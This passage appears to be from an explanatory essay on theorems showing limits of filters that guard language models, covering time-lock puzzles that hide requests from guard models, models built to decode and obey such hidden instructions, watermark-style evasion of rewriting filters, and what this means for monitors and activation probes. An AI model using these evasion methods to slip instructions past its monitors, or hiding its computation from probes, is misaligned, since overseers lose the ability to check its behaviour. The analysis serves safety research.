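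Ball and colleagues argue that this is realistic because guard models are much smaller than the models they protect. Llama Guard 4, for instance, has about 12 billion parameters. But the theorem doesn't necessarily cover a guard with a tenth or a hundredth of the protected model's parameters.

A time-lock puzzle constrains a filter by the number of steps it can take in sequence, not by its total computing, so the number of parameters isn't quite the right comparison either. A model that reasons in writing takes many steps in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it, while a guard that gives an immediate verdict takes only as many as it has layers. The theorem is therefore probably more relevant to label-only guards than to guards that reason at length, although standard benchmarks show little difference between the two kinds.

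### Who built the model?

The theorem establishes that a model with this weakness exists, but Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that it doesn't show that any particular deployed model has it. The proof wraps an ordinary model in a new one that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions it finds. The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret, but someone must have built the model to behave this way.

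A company that filters its own chatbot has presumably not done that. The theorem better fits a regulator or customer who wants to put a filter around a model that somebody else built and won't let them inspect. Ball and colleagues have this situation in mind and conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals.

The limit is stronger if the attacker and the model cooperate. The lecture notes describe variants in which the two share a secret key or the model publishes a public key. These variants rule out every filter with a feasible running time, including those much more powerful than the model.

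An honestly built model might also do some of the same work just by following a user's instructions. Ball and colleagues cite a later attack, inspired by their proof, that succeeded against several companies' production models in 2025. This shows that the gap in computing power between filters and models was a real weakness in those systems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an attack will work on future ones.

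### Harm that takes too long to work out

Ball and colleagues have a second theorem that applies to exchange classifiers, which are filters that read the answer together with the request. The argument about codes in *LLM Censorship* doesn't apply to these filters. The second theorem holds even when the filter uses more computing power than the model.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the outside world determines how harmful an answer is, and that this can take far longer than any computation the filter could run. Ball and colleagues then use time-lock puzzles again to construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones.

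Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that reduces costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. The advice about burning oil is an easy case, because people already know what happens. They write that ultimately the only way to judge an answer's harm is to carry it out in the world. That claim is too strong for the many hazards whose consequences are described in ordinary safety leaflets, but it fairly describes plans whose effects nobody can predict.

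A third theorem covers filters that rewrite a request instead of rejecting it. It uses watermarks, which are hidden signals that developers put into a model's text to prove later where it came from. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can survive it too, so a filter limited to that kind of editing isn't guaranteed to remove the request.

### Have recent discoveries weakened the assumptions?

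In late 2026, AI systems settled several questions about how hard certain problems are to compute. Rice's theorem still stands because it doesn't depend on any unproved claim about which problems are hard. The theorems from Ball and colleagues do depend on such claims, so the new results could affect them.

The largest threat would be a proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. One-way functions would then not exist. The question was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. He believes that P and NP are different and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He also notes that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow for anyone to use, and cryptography might then survive in practice.

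In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one of the faster algorithms. The refutation doesn't directly affect the filtering theorems, which don't assume the hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't apply to NP problems in general, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm also has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in a computer's memory.

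The original time-lock puzzle uses a large number like those used in RSA encryption, and anyone who can find the number's two prime factors can skip the slow steps. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that numbers of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, so a puzzle would only need a large enough number.

A quantum computer could break RSA-based puzzles of any practical size. Ball and colleagues therefore mention newer puzzles that rely on a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about recovering hidden numbers from slightly inaccurate equations. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm that AI at Anthropic discovered for two structured versions of that problem. The algorithm is too slow to be practical even on a large quantum computer. It would help a filter only if the filter had such a computer and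 the puzzle relied on one of those two versions.

If one of the assumptions did not hold, the proof that filters must sometimes fail would no longer apply, but filters could still fail for other reasons.

### What the theorems mean for a working monitor

These proofs concern the worst case, in which someone has designed the text to be as hard to detect as possible, and under their definitions, a filter fails unless it is essentially perfect. They therefore can't be used to predict how often a monitor will miss an ordinary euphemism. All of them are consistent with a filter that catches 99.9% of the hazards in real traffic or one that catches only 5%.

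A lack of computing power almost certainly did not cause the misses in Karne's test. The indirect requests contained no puzzle, and retraining Qwen3Guard on new examples removed most of its misses without making the model larger, so it already had enough computing power to catch those requests.

The proofs also establish only that an attack exists, not that a given person can find it, so they don't show that making attacks harder is pointless. Testers took longer to break Anthropic's exchange classifier than the design it replaced. Cryptography itself relies on making problems hard to solve. A time-lock puzzle only delays the person solving it, and the theorem about request filters holds only if that delay is long enough.

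Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing as the model uses. They also say that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. This doesn't follow, because an activation probe reuses the model's own computing and adds very little. If a model has to decode a hidden request before acting on it, the decoded request must be present somewhere in its computation, and a probe could in principle find it there.

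This is a good reason to include a monitor that shares the model's computation. The theorems allow for a working monitor of this kind but don't prove that one exists. The information might be present in a form that a simple probe can't read, and a model built to deceive could hide it. Probes can also miss the same things the model misses, as Gemma's did with indirect requests.

Using a separate monitor as capable as the model would close the gap in computing power, but Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that someone would then have to make sure the monitor was safe. They add that even such a monitor might be vulnerable to attacks designed specifically for it.

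Access to internals is also no help with facts that the model never receives, such as the friends' private agreement about "the dentist appointment".
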